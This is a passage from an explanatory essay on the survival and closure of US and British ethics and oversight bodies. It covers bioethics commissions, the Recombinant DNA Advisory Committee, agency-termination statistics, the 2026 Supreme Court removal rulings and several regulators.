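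The President's Commission had the same power, extended to every federal agency, but it deliberately made few specific recommendations. Its two most influential reports relied on persuasion, since no state had a duty to respond. Every state adopted a statute modelled on the commission's definition of death, and courts and legislatures came to rely on its report about when patients may refuse life-sustaining treatment. The commission failed to persuade the federal research offices, which have never acted on its report about compensating people injured in research, a measure the Tuskegee panel had asked for in 1973.

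### The Ethics Advisory Board and the block on IVF research

The National Commission had recommended a standing body for difficult cases. The department accepted the recommendation and wrote an Ethics Advisory Board into its regulations, and the secretary appointed the members in 1978. Unlike the commissions, this board could examine individual research proposals. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) records that it could advise the secretary on fetal research that exceeded the usual limits on risk. The regulations also barred the department from funding research on human in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the joining of egg and sperm outside the body, unless the board had reviewed it.

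The board took up IVF first, and in 1979 it set out the conditions under which the government could fund IVF research. By then Congress had created the President's Commission, and policymakers confused it with the board, although the commission debated general questions and had no part in approving individual grants. Congress persuaded the department to give the board's money to the commission. The department disbanded the board in 1980 on instructions from the White House science office.

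The regulation remained in place. An IVF proposal could still pass scientific review at NIH, but the department could not fund it without a further review by a board that had no members. This blocked funding without anyone having to announce a ban or vote for one. NIH estimated that between 1980 and 1987 researchers did not write or submit more than 100 applications because they knew that no board would consider them. The estimate can only be rough, since NIH never received these applications.

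In 1988 an Office of Technology Assessment report on infertility renewed public debate about the missing board, which had operated for about two years, and the department promised to restore it. The proposed charter provided for 21 members with overlapping four-year terms and about ten meetings a year. Nearly 200 people signed comments on the plan, and a clear majority supported it. Officials drafted a revised charter in the last days of the Reagan administration, but nobody signed it, and the board did not return under George H. W. Bush. The board's absence blocked funding for thirteen years, until Congress removed the requirement for board review in 1993.

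The vacancy also affected fetal tissue research. In 1987 NIH faced a proposal to implant fetal tissue from induced abortions into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. It had no Ethics Advisory Board to consult, so its director turned to the assistant secretary for health, who suspended funding for such transplants and told NIH to convene a special panel. In December 1988 the panel voted 17 to 4 that it was acceptable for the government to fund this research, with safeguards. The NIH director agreed, but the health secretary extended the suspension, which lasted until President Clinton lifted it in January 1993.

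Even a working Ethics Advisory Board might not have opened up federal funding for IVF research. In 1994, an NIH panel recommended allowing researchers to create embryos for some studies. President Clinton adopted many of the panel's other recommendations, but within hours of its report he directed NIH not to fund the creation of embryos for research. He had to refuse publicly and in his own name, which nobody had to do for IVF while the Ethics Advisory Board had no members.

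### Why nobody kept the commissions going

Most of the commissions had an end date and would close unless a new law or order extended them. Supporters of the National Commission tried to make it permanent and failed, according to EBSCO's *Presidential Advisory Commission Studies Medical and Research Ethics*. Its successor received a three-month extension.

An end date makes it easy to close an advisory body, but bodies without one have also closed. Federal regulations required the Ethics Advisory Board as a standing body, but it still closed. New Jersey's legislature created a permanent bioethics commission in 1985, and about six years later the commission had no funding. A former staff member told the Office of Technology Assessment that three of the four legislators on the commission disapproved of its existence and spent much of their time trying to disband it. New York's Task Force on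 Life and the Law depended on a new appropriation every year, yet it was still at work in 1993, and the state had enacted all its recommendations in some form. A former task force staff member thought closed meetings helped by protecting members from political pressure, but federal law generally requires a national commission to meet in public.

From 1994 on, presidents created all the national commissions, and each president wanted his own. Clinton's commission expired in 2001, the year Bush created his council, which closed in 2009, the year Obama ordered a replacement. Part of the reason was disagreement about what a commission is for. Bush's council, under its first chairman, Leon Kass, preferred to set out competing moral positions, while the others looked for consensus. In *A Broader Bioethics*, Schwartz (2017) thinks that commentators make too much of such differences and overlook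 how alike the commissions were. If he is right, new presidents were replacing bodies that could have continued with new members.

The President's Commission of 1980 to 1983 did continue through a change of president. Its members served staggered terms, and Ronald Reagan filled eight vacancies on a body that Jimmy Carter had first appointed. Capron wants the next commission to follow this model but with no end date. He points to France's national ethics committee, which dates from February 1983. Successive French presidents have replaced its members as their terms ended, and by 2017 it had issued more than 120 reports. Capron led the President's Commission, so he may favor its design, but the French committee is good evidence that such a body can outlast changes of government.

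Disputes over abortion did the most damage to the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee. Congress created it in 1985 under a board of twelve members of Congress, split equally between the parties and the two chambers. Party leaders took almost a year to appoint the board, and the board took about two and a half more to appoint the committee. Congress had told the committee to study fetal research, genetic engineering and the feeding of dying patients. It first met in September 1988, less than a week before it was due to expire, and met once more in February 1989. The senators on the board then split over who should be chairman, with supporters of abortion rights on one side and opponents on the other. Congress cut the committee's budget and would not let it spend the rest until the vacancies were filled. The committee closed without issuing a report.

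Any national commission on medicine was likely to run into the dispute over abortion, because IVF, fetal tissue and embryo research all touch on it. New York's task force did not take up abortion itself. The dispute continued after the commissions ended. The National Catholic Bioethics Center complains that NIH under Biden disbanded a special ethics board created only in 2019, during Trump's first term.

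Also, few people needed a national commission to keep running. Researchers cannot start work without a local review board's approval, but a national commission mostly produced reports, which people could still use after it closed. The Ethics Advisory Board was an exception because IVF researchers could not get federal grants without it. Some of them presumably signed the comments of 1988, but they still could not get a charter signed. The block covered only federal money, so privately funded clinics and researchers could carry on, which probably weakened the pressure to sign one.

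The ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, the federal effort to map human genes, had guaranteed funding in the same period. NIH and the Department of Energy set aside between 3 and 5 per cent of their genome budgets for research on the project's ethical and social effects. NIH alone spent $5.11 million on this in 1992, when no general commission was operating. But no formal route connected the research to policy, and the programme's effect was uncertain.

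Capron also describes uses of a commission that have little to do with its advice, as do Brian and Cook-Deegan. Officials can refer a topic to a commission when they must appear to take it seriously but want to be rid of it, or when they want time for tempers to cool. In 1980, three national religious organisations pressed the White House about human genetic engineering, and it referred the question to the President's Commission. The commission's report calmed the most anxious critics and proposed ways for existing agencies to oversee the work. Once a commission has settled a controversy in this way, officials no longer have that reason to keep it.

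Eight cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed. The most basic cause seems to be that nobody needed the bodies, since this was true of all of them except the Ethics Advisory Board, including those that avoided the issue of abortion. Bodies that nobody needed then lapsed when they reached an end date or the president changed.

### The committee that reviewed gene splicing

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) lasted 45 years, longer than the eight ethics commissions combined. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms. The technique had not yet hurt anyone, but some of them worried that altered viruses might cause cancer. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments and asked NIH to appoint advisers on the risks. NIH created the RAC that October and issued safety guidelines for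 the research in 1976. This chronology comes from the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014).

The committee later began reviewing gene therapy, in which doctors put new genetic material into patients. It approved its first clinical protocol in 1988, after a dispute with investigators who were reluctant to hand over safety data. Researchers needed the committee's approval, a power that no national ethics commission had. But the FDA had decided in 1984 to regulate gene therapy as well, so two federal bodies were judging the same trials.

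In 1996 the director of NIH proposed abolishing the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). It survived as an adviser, and from 1997 only the FDA could approve a gene therapy trial. Jesse Gelsinger's death in one such trial in 1999 briefly reversed the RAC's decline, and in 2000 NIH changed its guidelines so that the RAC gave its advice before local committees reviewed a trial. But in 2014 an Institute of Medicine panel advised that the RAC should review individual trials only in exceptional circumstances, such as when a trial used a new method of delivering genes.

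In 2016 NIH tightened the criteria for public review of gene therapy protocols by the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The RAC had previously reviewed about 20 per cent of protocols in public, but only 1 per cent met the new criteria, according to NIH. In April 2019 NIH ended these reviews and renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which would discuss emerging biotechnologies in general.

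Whether NExTRAC still exists is unclear. NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025), an official notice of 10 September, announced that the agency was re-establishing the committee. The committee met online on 29 September, and NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) set aside the first 25 minutes for a welcome and recognition of its accomplishments. Members presented their plan for involving the public in clinical research to NIH director Jay Bhattacharya, who praised it. They also learned that this meeting would be their last, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. NIH's website still describes the committee in the present tense. The committee may have a charter but no working members, much as the Ethics Advisory Board remained in the regulations after 1980.

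### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain technical subjects to its members, not in response to a scandal. A board drawn equally from both parties and both chambers supervised the office, which wrote hundreds of studies. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own collection of its publications, credits it with influencing many pieces of legislation. In the office's report on fiscal year 1994, an outgoing chairman acknowledged that some people were questioning its value. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 and it closed, although the law that created it stayed in force.

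Two years before Congress defunded it, the Office of Technology Assessment examined why ethics commissions succeed. It concluded that they need adequate money and staff, a flexible agenda and reasonable freedom from political interference. These conditions describe commissions that did good work, but they are less useful for predicting which ones last. The office had a large body of work and a board split equally between the parties, but neither protected it when Congress wanted to save money. Congress had modelled the board overseeing the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee on the office's board, and the equal split had helped to produce the deadlock there.

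The Office of Technology Assessment was easier to close in one step than the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) because Congress could pass laws without reading the office's assessments. Gene therapy trials had to go through the RAC for years, so NIH had to rewrite its guidelines several times and transfer the RAC's work elsewhere before it could do without the committee.

### When closing a body is the right decision

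James Wilson, a gene therapy researcher and journal editor, welcomed the RAC's withdrawal from gene therapy in an editorial called "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done". He thought the committee had played an essential part in the field's development and that this was the right time for it to leave (Medical Xpress, 2018). NIH also argued that other bodies now reviewed the same trials and that no other area of clinical research had to go through so many layers of review.

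Wilson had led the trial in which Gelsinger died, and researchers in his position stood to gain from lighter review. NIH's figure of 1 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows how few trials met criteria that NIH had just narrowed, and is little help in estimating how many would have benefited from a public discussion. The Institute of Medicine's panel provides better evidence, because it was asked to assess whether the reviews were still necessary and found that most were not.

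The argument is strongest where a body had a limited task or another body has taken the task over. The committee on radiation experiments investigated research in which the government had exposed people to radiation, reported in 1995 and stopped. It had called for a national commission to interpret research ethics in public, and President Clinton ordered the creation of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission on 3 October that year. The argument is nearly as strong for the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), because the FDA and local committees took over the safety reviews, but NIH did not replace the public discussion of individual trials.

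No other body replaced the Ethics Advisory Board. Clinton's commission could not have replaced it, because its founding order limited it to identifying broad principles and citing specific projects only as illustrations.

For the general commissions, the answer depends on how much good they were doing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Free the National Bioethics Commission* asked what value the Clinton and Bush bodies could have had when so many questions before them went unresolved. Brian and Cook-Deegan reply that airing a disagreement can be useful even when no policy follows. This is plausible but hard to test, and it would excuse almost any commission. Capron makes a more practical case for a standing body. Medicine keeps producing new dilemmas, and appointing a commission after a dilemma arises takes time. The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee took more than three years to hold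 its first meeting.

### The end of the health secretary's advisers on research ethics

The federal government still had a smaller body for questions about research on people, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the health secretary and OHRP. HHS records show that the department chartered it in October 2002, replacing a committee whose charter had expired that July. Its volunteer members wrote advice on problems that were new to local boards, such as clinical trials run partly outside clinics and the use of artificial intelligence in research on people.

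In September 2024 the HHS secretary renewed SACHRP's charter until 1 October 2026 (HHS, *Charter Renewal of the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protection*, 2024). After the change of administration, the department cancelled the committee's meeting planned for 19 March 2025, then terminated the committee effective 31 March, eighteen months before the charter was due to expire. Two lawyers, Bourque and Hesse, pointed out in *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (2025) that closing a committee of volunteers would save almost nothing.

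The department does not seem to have singled out research ethics. According to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, it had 273 advisory committees at the start of 2025 and closed 75 of them that year, including 49 at NIH. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) describes the closure of committees elsewhere in the government, including ones on fisheries and space science. Officials can evidently close a committee before the end date in its charter.

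Unlike the earlier commissions, SACHRP had the support of an organised profession, the people who run local review boards. They could not save the committee, but PRIM&R, the association for research ethics staff, now keeps a public archive of its recommendations, which it introduces in *SACHRP Committee*. Former members have also formed a private committee to continue giving advice.

The private committee can choose its own subjects and publish what it likes, and no health secretary can dissolve it. Local boards are free to follow its advice, as they were with SACHRP's, but it has no official channel to the secretary. SACHRP's recommendations were never binding, but the department's leaders received each one for consideration. Eight of the department's agencies also had non-voting representatives on SACHRP, so members could learn how officials saw a problem before writing their advice. The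 private committee has no such representatives, and a board that relies on the committee's reading of the Common Rule cannot assume that OHRP will interpret the rule the same way.

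## What legal independence does for survival

The health department could disband its research ethics advisers within weeks because no law required it to have any. Congress can make a body harder to abolish by creating it in statute, giving its members fixed terms, and limiting how many may come from one party. It can also add for-cause removal protection, which allows the president to dismiss members only for misconduct or neglect. Political scientists have used the records of several hundred US agencies to estimate how much most of these protections help a body survive. They did not measure the effect of for-cause protection, and a court ruling in June 2026 ended it for most of the agencies that had it.

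### How often the government closes agencies

The usual view was once that government agencies hardly ever close. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had closed. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this sample favoured survivors. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1960 was on neither year's list, so Kaufman could not count it. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the cabinet departments, which may be less likely to close than other agencies.

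Lewis instead studied the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 that appear in the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of defunct agencies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. The paper gives this share as 62 per cent, but the counts work out at 59 per cent, the figure Lewis printed two years later from almost the same data. Either way, it is fairly common for American government agencies to close.

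Lewis then asked which agencies closed sooner. He modelled the hazard rate, the probability that the government terminates an agency in a given year if it has survived until then. His method, the Cox proportional hazards model, assumes nothing about how the risk changes as an agency ages. It estimates only how much each circumstance multiplies that risk:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t. Most of the x's are 1 if a circumstance applies to the agency and 0 if it does not, and each β is a coefficient that Lewis estimated from the data. Exponentiating a coefficient gives a ratio of risks. For agencies that Congress created by statute, the coefficient is −0.73, and exp(−0.73) = 0.48. In any given year, such an agency has about half the risk of an otherwise similar one that a president or a department set up on its own authority.

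| Circumstance | Coefficient | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | −0.73 | 0.48 |
| The president's party differs from the party in office at its creation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 1.95 |
| The country is at war | 0.96 | 2.61 |
| The agency was temporary by design | 1.30 | 3.67 |

Lewis puts the effect of an opposing president at about 67 per cent, which differs slightly from the table because of rounding. The standard error on the statute coefficient is 0.14, so the true ratio probably lies between about 0.37 and 0.63.

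The ratios multiply, so a statute only partly offsets hostile politics. Without a statute, an agency facing an opposing president and unified government runs about 3.3 times the risk of one with a friendly president and divided government. A statute lowers that to about 1.6 times. Lewis found that agencies were in the greatest danger when one party had created them while controlling both branches and the other party later controlled both. These agencies were about 20 per cent less likely than others to last ten years.

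A statute helps an agency survive because closing it then takes a new law, and because the agency tends to gain allies on the committees that wrote the original law. Several of the new AI institutes have no statute and so lack both advantages. But a statute does not oblige Congress to keep funding an agency, and in 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had one. Part of the estimated effect may also arise because Congress legislates mainly for work it already wants to last. Lewis could control for an agency's size and whether it was temporary, but not for how much anyone wanted it.

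### Fixed terms and party balance

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) examines the features that shield an agency from the president. The coefficients in its main model describe how long an agency lasts, not its yearly risk of being terminated, so a positive coefficient means a longer life.

Fixed terms were the weakest of the protections. Fifty-nine of the agencies had them, and the coefficient of 0.43 implies a life about one and a half times as long. But the standard error is 0.33, so the data are compatible with no effect. Lewis estimates that an agency with fixed terms has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25 per cent for one without.

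Party-balance rules, which limit how many of a commission's members may belong to the same party, had a larger effect. The coefficient of 1.16 implies a life about three times as long, although only 23 agencies had such a rule. The effect was even larger for agencies allowed to bypass the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews other agencies' budget requests. Lewis estimates that agencies exempt from this review had a close to 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 per cent for the rest.

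Independent regulators in the United States are typically commissions, with several members who vote. This form seems to shorten an agency's life, though people tend to assume the opposite. With other features held constant, agencies under a single head were about three times as likely as commissions to last fifty years. Lewis suggests that commissions are easier targets because they have a reputation for being slow and inefficient. Added together, his coefficients imply that a commission protected only by fixed terms lasts about three quarters as long as an ordinary agency under one head, while a commission that also has party balance lasts nearly two and a half times as long as that agency. Anyone designing an oversight body as a commission should therefore give more weight to rules about who may serve than to fixed terms.

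Lewis argues that shielded agencies last longer because they make policy close to what the middle of Congress wants. No single president can pull them far in one direction, and the views of the middle of Congress change slowly, so Congress rarely ends up with an agency it dislikes. The argument is reasonable, but Lewis had to assume the crucial step because nobody had a measure of policy that works across hundreds of agencies.

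Lewis did not record whether the president needed cause to dismiss an agency's members. Fixed terms and for-cause protection often go together, but not always, so the weak result for fixed terms is only a hint that for-cause protection may have done little to help agencies survive.

### Age, deficits and performance

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) tested two theories of how an agency's risk of being closed changes with age. In the older theory, the risk falls every year as the agency gains clients and supporters. In Carpenter and Lewis's own model, a politician cannot see directly whether an agency is any good, and learns about it mainly from occasional failures that reach the news. Closing the agency is costly and practically irreversible, so the politician waits for more evidence before acting. The risk should therefore start low, rise as failures accumulate,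 and fall again for agencies that survive this period.

The data roughly follow that pattern. When the risk is estimated separately for each year of an agency's life, it peaks in either the second or the fifth year, though it is unclear which, and is clearly lower in several later years. The initial rise is less certain, because the difference between the first and fifth years is significant only at about the 10 per cent level. Two smoother versions of the model also show the risk rising and then falling, but with a peak somewhere between the fifth and twelfth years.

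Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies are safer when the government is short of money. An extra $100 billion of deficit went with a risk of closure about a third lower, even though politicians who want to close an agency nearly always say it will save money. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, because the government has to pay departing staff and win over the agency's supporters, and somebody else usually has to take on the work. These costs protect only bodies with staff and duties. A committee of volunteers, like the one the health department closed in 2025, costs almost nothing to close.

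British evidence helps test whether these findings depend on the American separation of powers. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) studied UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies carry out the work of government departments at some distance from ministers. Ministers tended to terminate agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those getting a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not make termination more likely, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget had some protection.

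This finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an oversight body can secure its future by doing good work. It is also hard to reconcile with the learning model, in which politicians close agencies because they fail. The finding and the model could both be true if politicians respond to spectacular failures and ignore ordinary targets. Overseers have a further difficulty because the harms they prevent are less visible than the scandals reported when they fail.

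### What the survival figures leave out

The American data exclude every body whose only job was to give advice. That removes nearly all the national ethics commissions, the oversight bodies that closed most often, so the 59 per cent figure does not give the odds for a new ethics commission. The figure for commissions that can only advise would probably be much higher.

"Terminated" also covers many cases in which an agency's work continued. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, its place in government and some of its functions, even if most of its staff carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration ended four smaller narcotics agencies, which presumably pleased people who wanted stricter drug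 enforcement. On a strict reading, the federal office that protects research subjects might count as terminated in 2000, when it moved out of NIH and gained a new name and more authority.

None of these studies records whether a scandal led to an agency's creation, so they cannot show whether bodies created after scandals last longer than others, or whether the memory of the scandal protects them for a while and then fades. A researcher could test this by adding one variable to Lewis's data, though they would have to defend their definition of a scandal. The figures also measure only survival, so a body that keeps its name and budget but stops restraining anyone counts as a success in every model.

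### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and consumer deception. It has five seats with seven-year terms, and the 1914 law that created it allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the three grounds in the law.

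Slaughter sued, and she had a strong precedent. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the same commission, without giving a cause. Two years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the justices ruled unanimously that Congress could protect commissioners from being fired without cause. They reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not exercise the president's power. Congress went on to create many more agencies on this model, including some that protect people from discrimination at work and from dangerous toys (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

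The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion argues from accountability. The Constitution gives the executive power to one elected president, who must see that the laws are faithfully carried out. Nobody can do this alone, so other officers act on the president's behalf. If the president cannot dismiss them, he cannot answer for what they do, and voters who dislike the result do not know whom to punish. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, and Roberts regards all of this as carrying out the law. He concludes that its commissioners use the president's power and that the president may dismiss them at will.

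Roberts also denies that independent agencies were ever independent of politics. Congress still writes their laws and controls their funding, so an official who no longer fears the president has more reason to please Congress. In his view, the long practice of creating such agencies does not make them constitutional, because politicians can favor an arrangement that violates the Constitution.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. She argues that the Constitution does not address whether Congress may limit the reasons for dismissing such officials, so it leaves the matter to Congress and the president. For about 140 years, under both parties, they have agreed that some decisions should depend on expertise and judgement rather than on who is in favour with the people in office. She also repeats a point from the 1935 case, that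 someone who can lose her job whenever another person pleases is unlikely to stand up to that person.

The accountability argument has some force for a body that regulates private companies, as William Humphrey's case illustrates. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes him as a former congressman with close ties to the lumber companies of the Northwest, which an FTC investigation had recently embarrassed. The protection that people defended as a way to shelter neutral experts had covered a man with close ties to an industry the commission was supposed to watch.

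The argument is much weaker for a body that watches the government. The Public Health Service ran the Tuskegee study, and its chain of command led up to the president, yet the study continued for forty years under seven presidents. Voters could not punish anyone for it because they had not heard of it. Elections can hold officials accountable only if someone finds out what they are doing and makes it public, and an overseer whom those officials can dismiss is less likely to do so.

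Gorsuch also raises the problem that Congress gave these agencies a great deal of power, apparently assuming presidents would not control them, and cannot easily take it back. A president can veto any attempt, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers, while granting the power took only a simple majority.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the justices decided that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is different. In August 2025 Trump had announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. Governors serve 14-year terms, and Cook's runs until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The law allows a president to remove governors only for cause.

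The justices ruled five to four that this protection is constitutional and that Cook was entitled to notice and a hearing before any removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). They did not decide whether the allegations were true. They also did not define "cause", so a later attempt at removal with better procedure might succeed, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*.

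The majority makes an exception for the Federal Reserve because it sees the Fed as the successor to two national banks that Congress chartered in the early republic, which influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control. An oversight body for research or technology could hardly point to a precedent that old, since the federal government did not require review committees outside its own hospital until 1966. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reports that Sotomayor considered the line between the two cases arbitrary. The exception is also narrow, so people who design new oversight bodies cannot count on it.

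The Slaughter opinion itself leaves a more promising opening. Roberts accepts that some bodies exercise no executive power, and mentions powers of investigation and information that help Congress make laws. Congress may still set up independent agencies to help with its own work. A body that investigates and publishes, but does not make rules or impose penalties, might therefore keep its members' protection from removal if Congress made it part of the legislature. It would then depend on Congress for money every year, as the Office of Technology Assessment did.

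The ruling covers the principal officers who run agencies and does not directly address lower-ranking officers and civil servants. But Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that it could be used to argue that the president may remove them too. If such arguments succeeded, they could matter more to research oversight than the president's power to remove commissioners. No president appoints the members of a university's review board, and the federal office that oversees the boards was already under the health secretary, but that office's inspectors are civil servants.

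### Which protections remain

Most of the features that Lewis studied are still lawful. The removal clause can be severed from the rest of the FTC's statute, so a president still needs an act of Congress to abolish the commission. The ruling does not affect the limits on how many commissioners may come from one party, or the right of some agencies to bypass the White House when they request money. Terms of office also remain in law, but they now only limit how long a member can serve without reappointment.

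The strongest protections in Lewis's results survive on paper, and one of the weakest, removal protection, is gone. But party balance probably relied on removal protection, because a limit on one party's seats does not require the president to fill the others. Trump dismissed the FTC's Democrats and nobody replaced them, so when the justices ruled, the commission had two members, both Republicans, and was still within the law.

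Custom also protected commissioners. Gorsuch notes that presidents generally behaved as if members of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission had removal protection, although neither agency ever had it in writing. Lewis's data cover agencies from 1946 to 1997, when presidents followed that custom. His estimate for party balance may therefore not apply to commissions whose minority members cannot expect to finish their terms.

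It is hard to predict how this will affect agencies' survival. If Lewis is right that shielded agencies last because their policies stay near the political centre of Congress, then agencies under the president's control will change policy more with each election and make more enemies. But a president who can replace an agency's leaders has less reason to abolish it. Early signs point to this second possibility, since Trump kept the FTC and removed the members who disagreed with him. Legal independence may turn out to have had less effect on whether agencies survive than on their political alignment.

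### A privacy board without a quorum

Dismissals can also leave a body in existence but unable to work. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether US counterterrorism programmes respect people's privacy and rights. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended such a board, and Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In its best-known report, published in 2014 after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance, a majority of the board concluded that the government had no legal basis for collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme the following year.

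The board needs a quorum of three members to make decisions. In January 2025 the White House asked its three Democrats to resign and dismissed them when they did not. One seat was already empty, so a single Republican remained. The staff could finish some work in progress, but the board could no longer open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. It still had only one member at the end of 2025. Its statute remained in force, and stopping this work had not required a budget cut, so the board would count as a surviving agency in Lewis's data.

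The privacy board had lacked a quorum before. After the 2007 law created it in its new form, it had no members until 2012, because presidents were slow to nominate people and the Senate was slow to confirm them. It lost its quorum again between 2017 and 2018. Presidents face little pressure to fill an empty board, as the Ethics Advisory Board's thirteen-year vacancy had already shown. That vacancy held up researchers who wanted grants, but an empty privacy board holds up nobody, since intelligence agencies do not need its approval for anything. The people with an interest in its work are those whose messages the agencies may be collecting, and most of them have no way of knowing whether theirs are.

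Two of the dismissed members went to court. The board's statute does not explicitly require cause for removal, but in May 2025 a federal judge inferred that requirement from the board's purpose and ruled in their favour. An appeals court suspended the order that summer. The board only reviews, advises and reports, so its members could try to argue that they exercise no executive power and that the Slaughter ruling does not apply to them. But Congress placed the board in the executive branch and left removal protection out of its statute, and both facts count against this argument.

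Much of the damage to the privacy board came from its quorum rule. The FTC's quorum is a majority of the commissioners in office, so it could continue with two. Under the same rule, the privacy board's one remaining member could have kept issuing reports, though a single member from the president's party is a doubtful check on the president. A high quorum keeps one faction from using a board as its instrument, but it also lets a president disable the board by emptying its seats. Congress could reduce this danger by letting members stay until their successors arrive, but that would help only when a president neglects to fill seats, because a president can now dismiss most such members at will.

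### A nuclear regulator that kept working

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Congress created it in 1974 because the old Atomic Energy Commission had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The new commission had almost every form of protection available, including five members with five-year terms, party balance, a quorum of three and the same for-cause removal clause as the FTC.

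On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the commission under President Biden and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had given no cause. Another commissioner resigned soon afterwards, bringing the commission closer to its minimum membership. The Senate then confirmed new members, and the commission continued to issue licences.

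The two boards fared differently mainly because of who needed them. No company may build or run a reactor without the commission's licence, so a commission without a quorum would have held up an industry that the administration wanted to expand. When people need an oversight body's approval, they have a reason to keep it running, and local review boards have the same advantage.

They do not necessarily want it to be strict, though. Three weeks before Hanson's dismissal, Trump had ordered the commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. An earlier order had brought many independent agencies' rules under White House review. The commission has survived and can act. It is harder to tell whether it still restrains the industry as much as before, because a regulator that approves reactors faster may have become more efficient or more lenient,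 and serious reactor accidents are too rare to show quickly which it is.

### Two British regulators that ministers failed to abolish

In 1999 parents in Liverpool learned that Alder Hey Children's Hospital had kept their dead children's organs without their knowledge. An official inquiry reported in 2001 that a pathologist there had removed and stored organs on a large scale. Other hospitals had also kept organs. Parliament responded with the Human Tissue Act 2004, which made consent the basis for keeping and using human tissue and created the Human Tissue Authority to license the places that keep and use it.

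Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, was a response to a new technique rather than a scandal. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock considered the ethics of IVF, and Parliament created the authority in 1990. It licenses fertility clinics and research on embryos.

In July 2010 a new coalition government marked both for abolition as part of a drive to reduce the number of public bodies. It planned to transfer their work to other regulators, chiefly the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes. The American figures suggest this was a dangerous time for them, because a different party had taken power and the government controlled both the executive and the legislature. Americans call this unified government, and any British government with a majority in Parliament has it.

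Both authorities survived and were still operating in 2025. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers transfer the authorities' functions without passing a new Act for each, but only after consulting and then obtaining Parliament's approval. Most respondents to the 2012 consultation opposed the transfer. In January 2013 the government dropped the plan and commissioned a review of how the two authorities could work more cheaply.

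The statutes helped the two authorities survive mostly by making abolition slow. The law forbade clinics and tissue banks to operate without a licence, so somebody had to keep licensing them, and ministers had to explain who would do it better. The consultation gave clinics, researchers and patients two years to prepare a response. Protection for individual members mattered little, because ministers wanted to abolish the organisations and had no objection to their members. Funding may also have helped. Since both authorities get much of their income from licence fees, abolishing them would have saved taxpayers less than it seemed. This is consistent with James and colleagues' findings on agencies that depend less on the government's budget, although their study did not include these two regulators, which are a different kind of body.

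The fertility regulator survived the same threat as the tissue regulator, although it had not been created in response to a scandal. Both regulators issued licences that other people needed, and in 2010 that probably mattered more to their survival than the memory of Alder Hey, though two cases cannot show that scandals make no difference.

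## How staff cuts weaken enforcement while the rules stand

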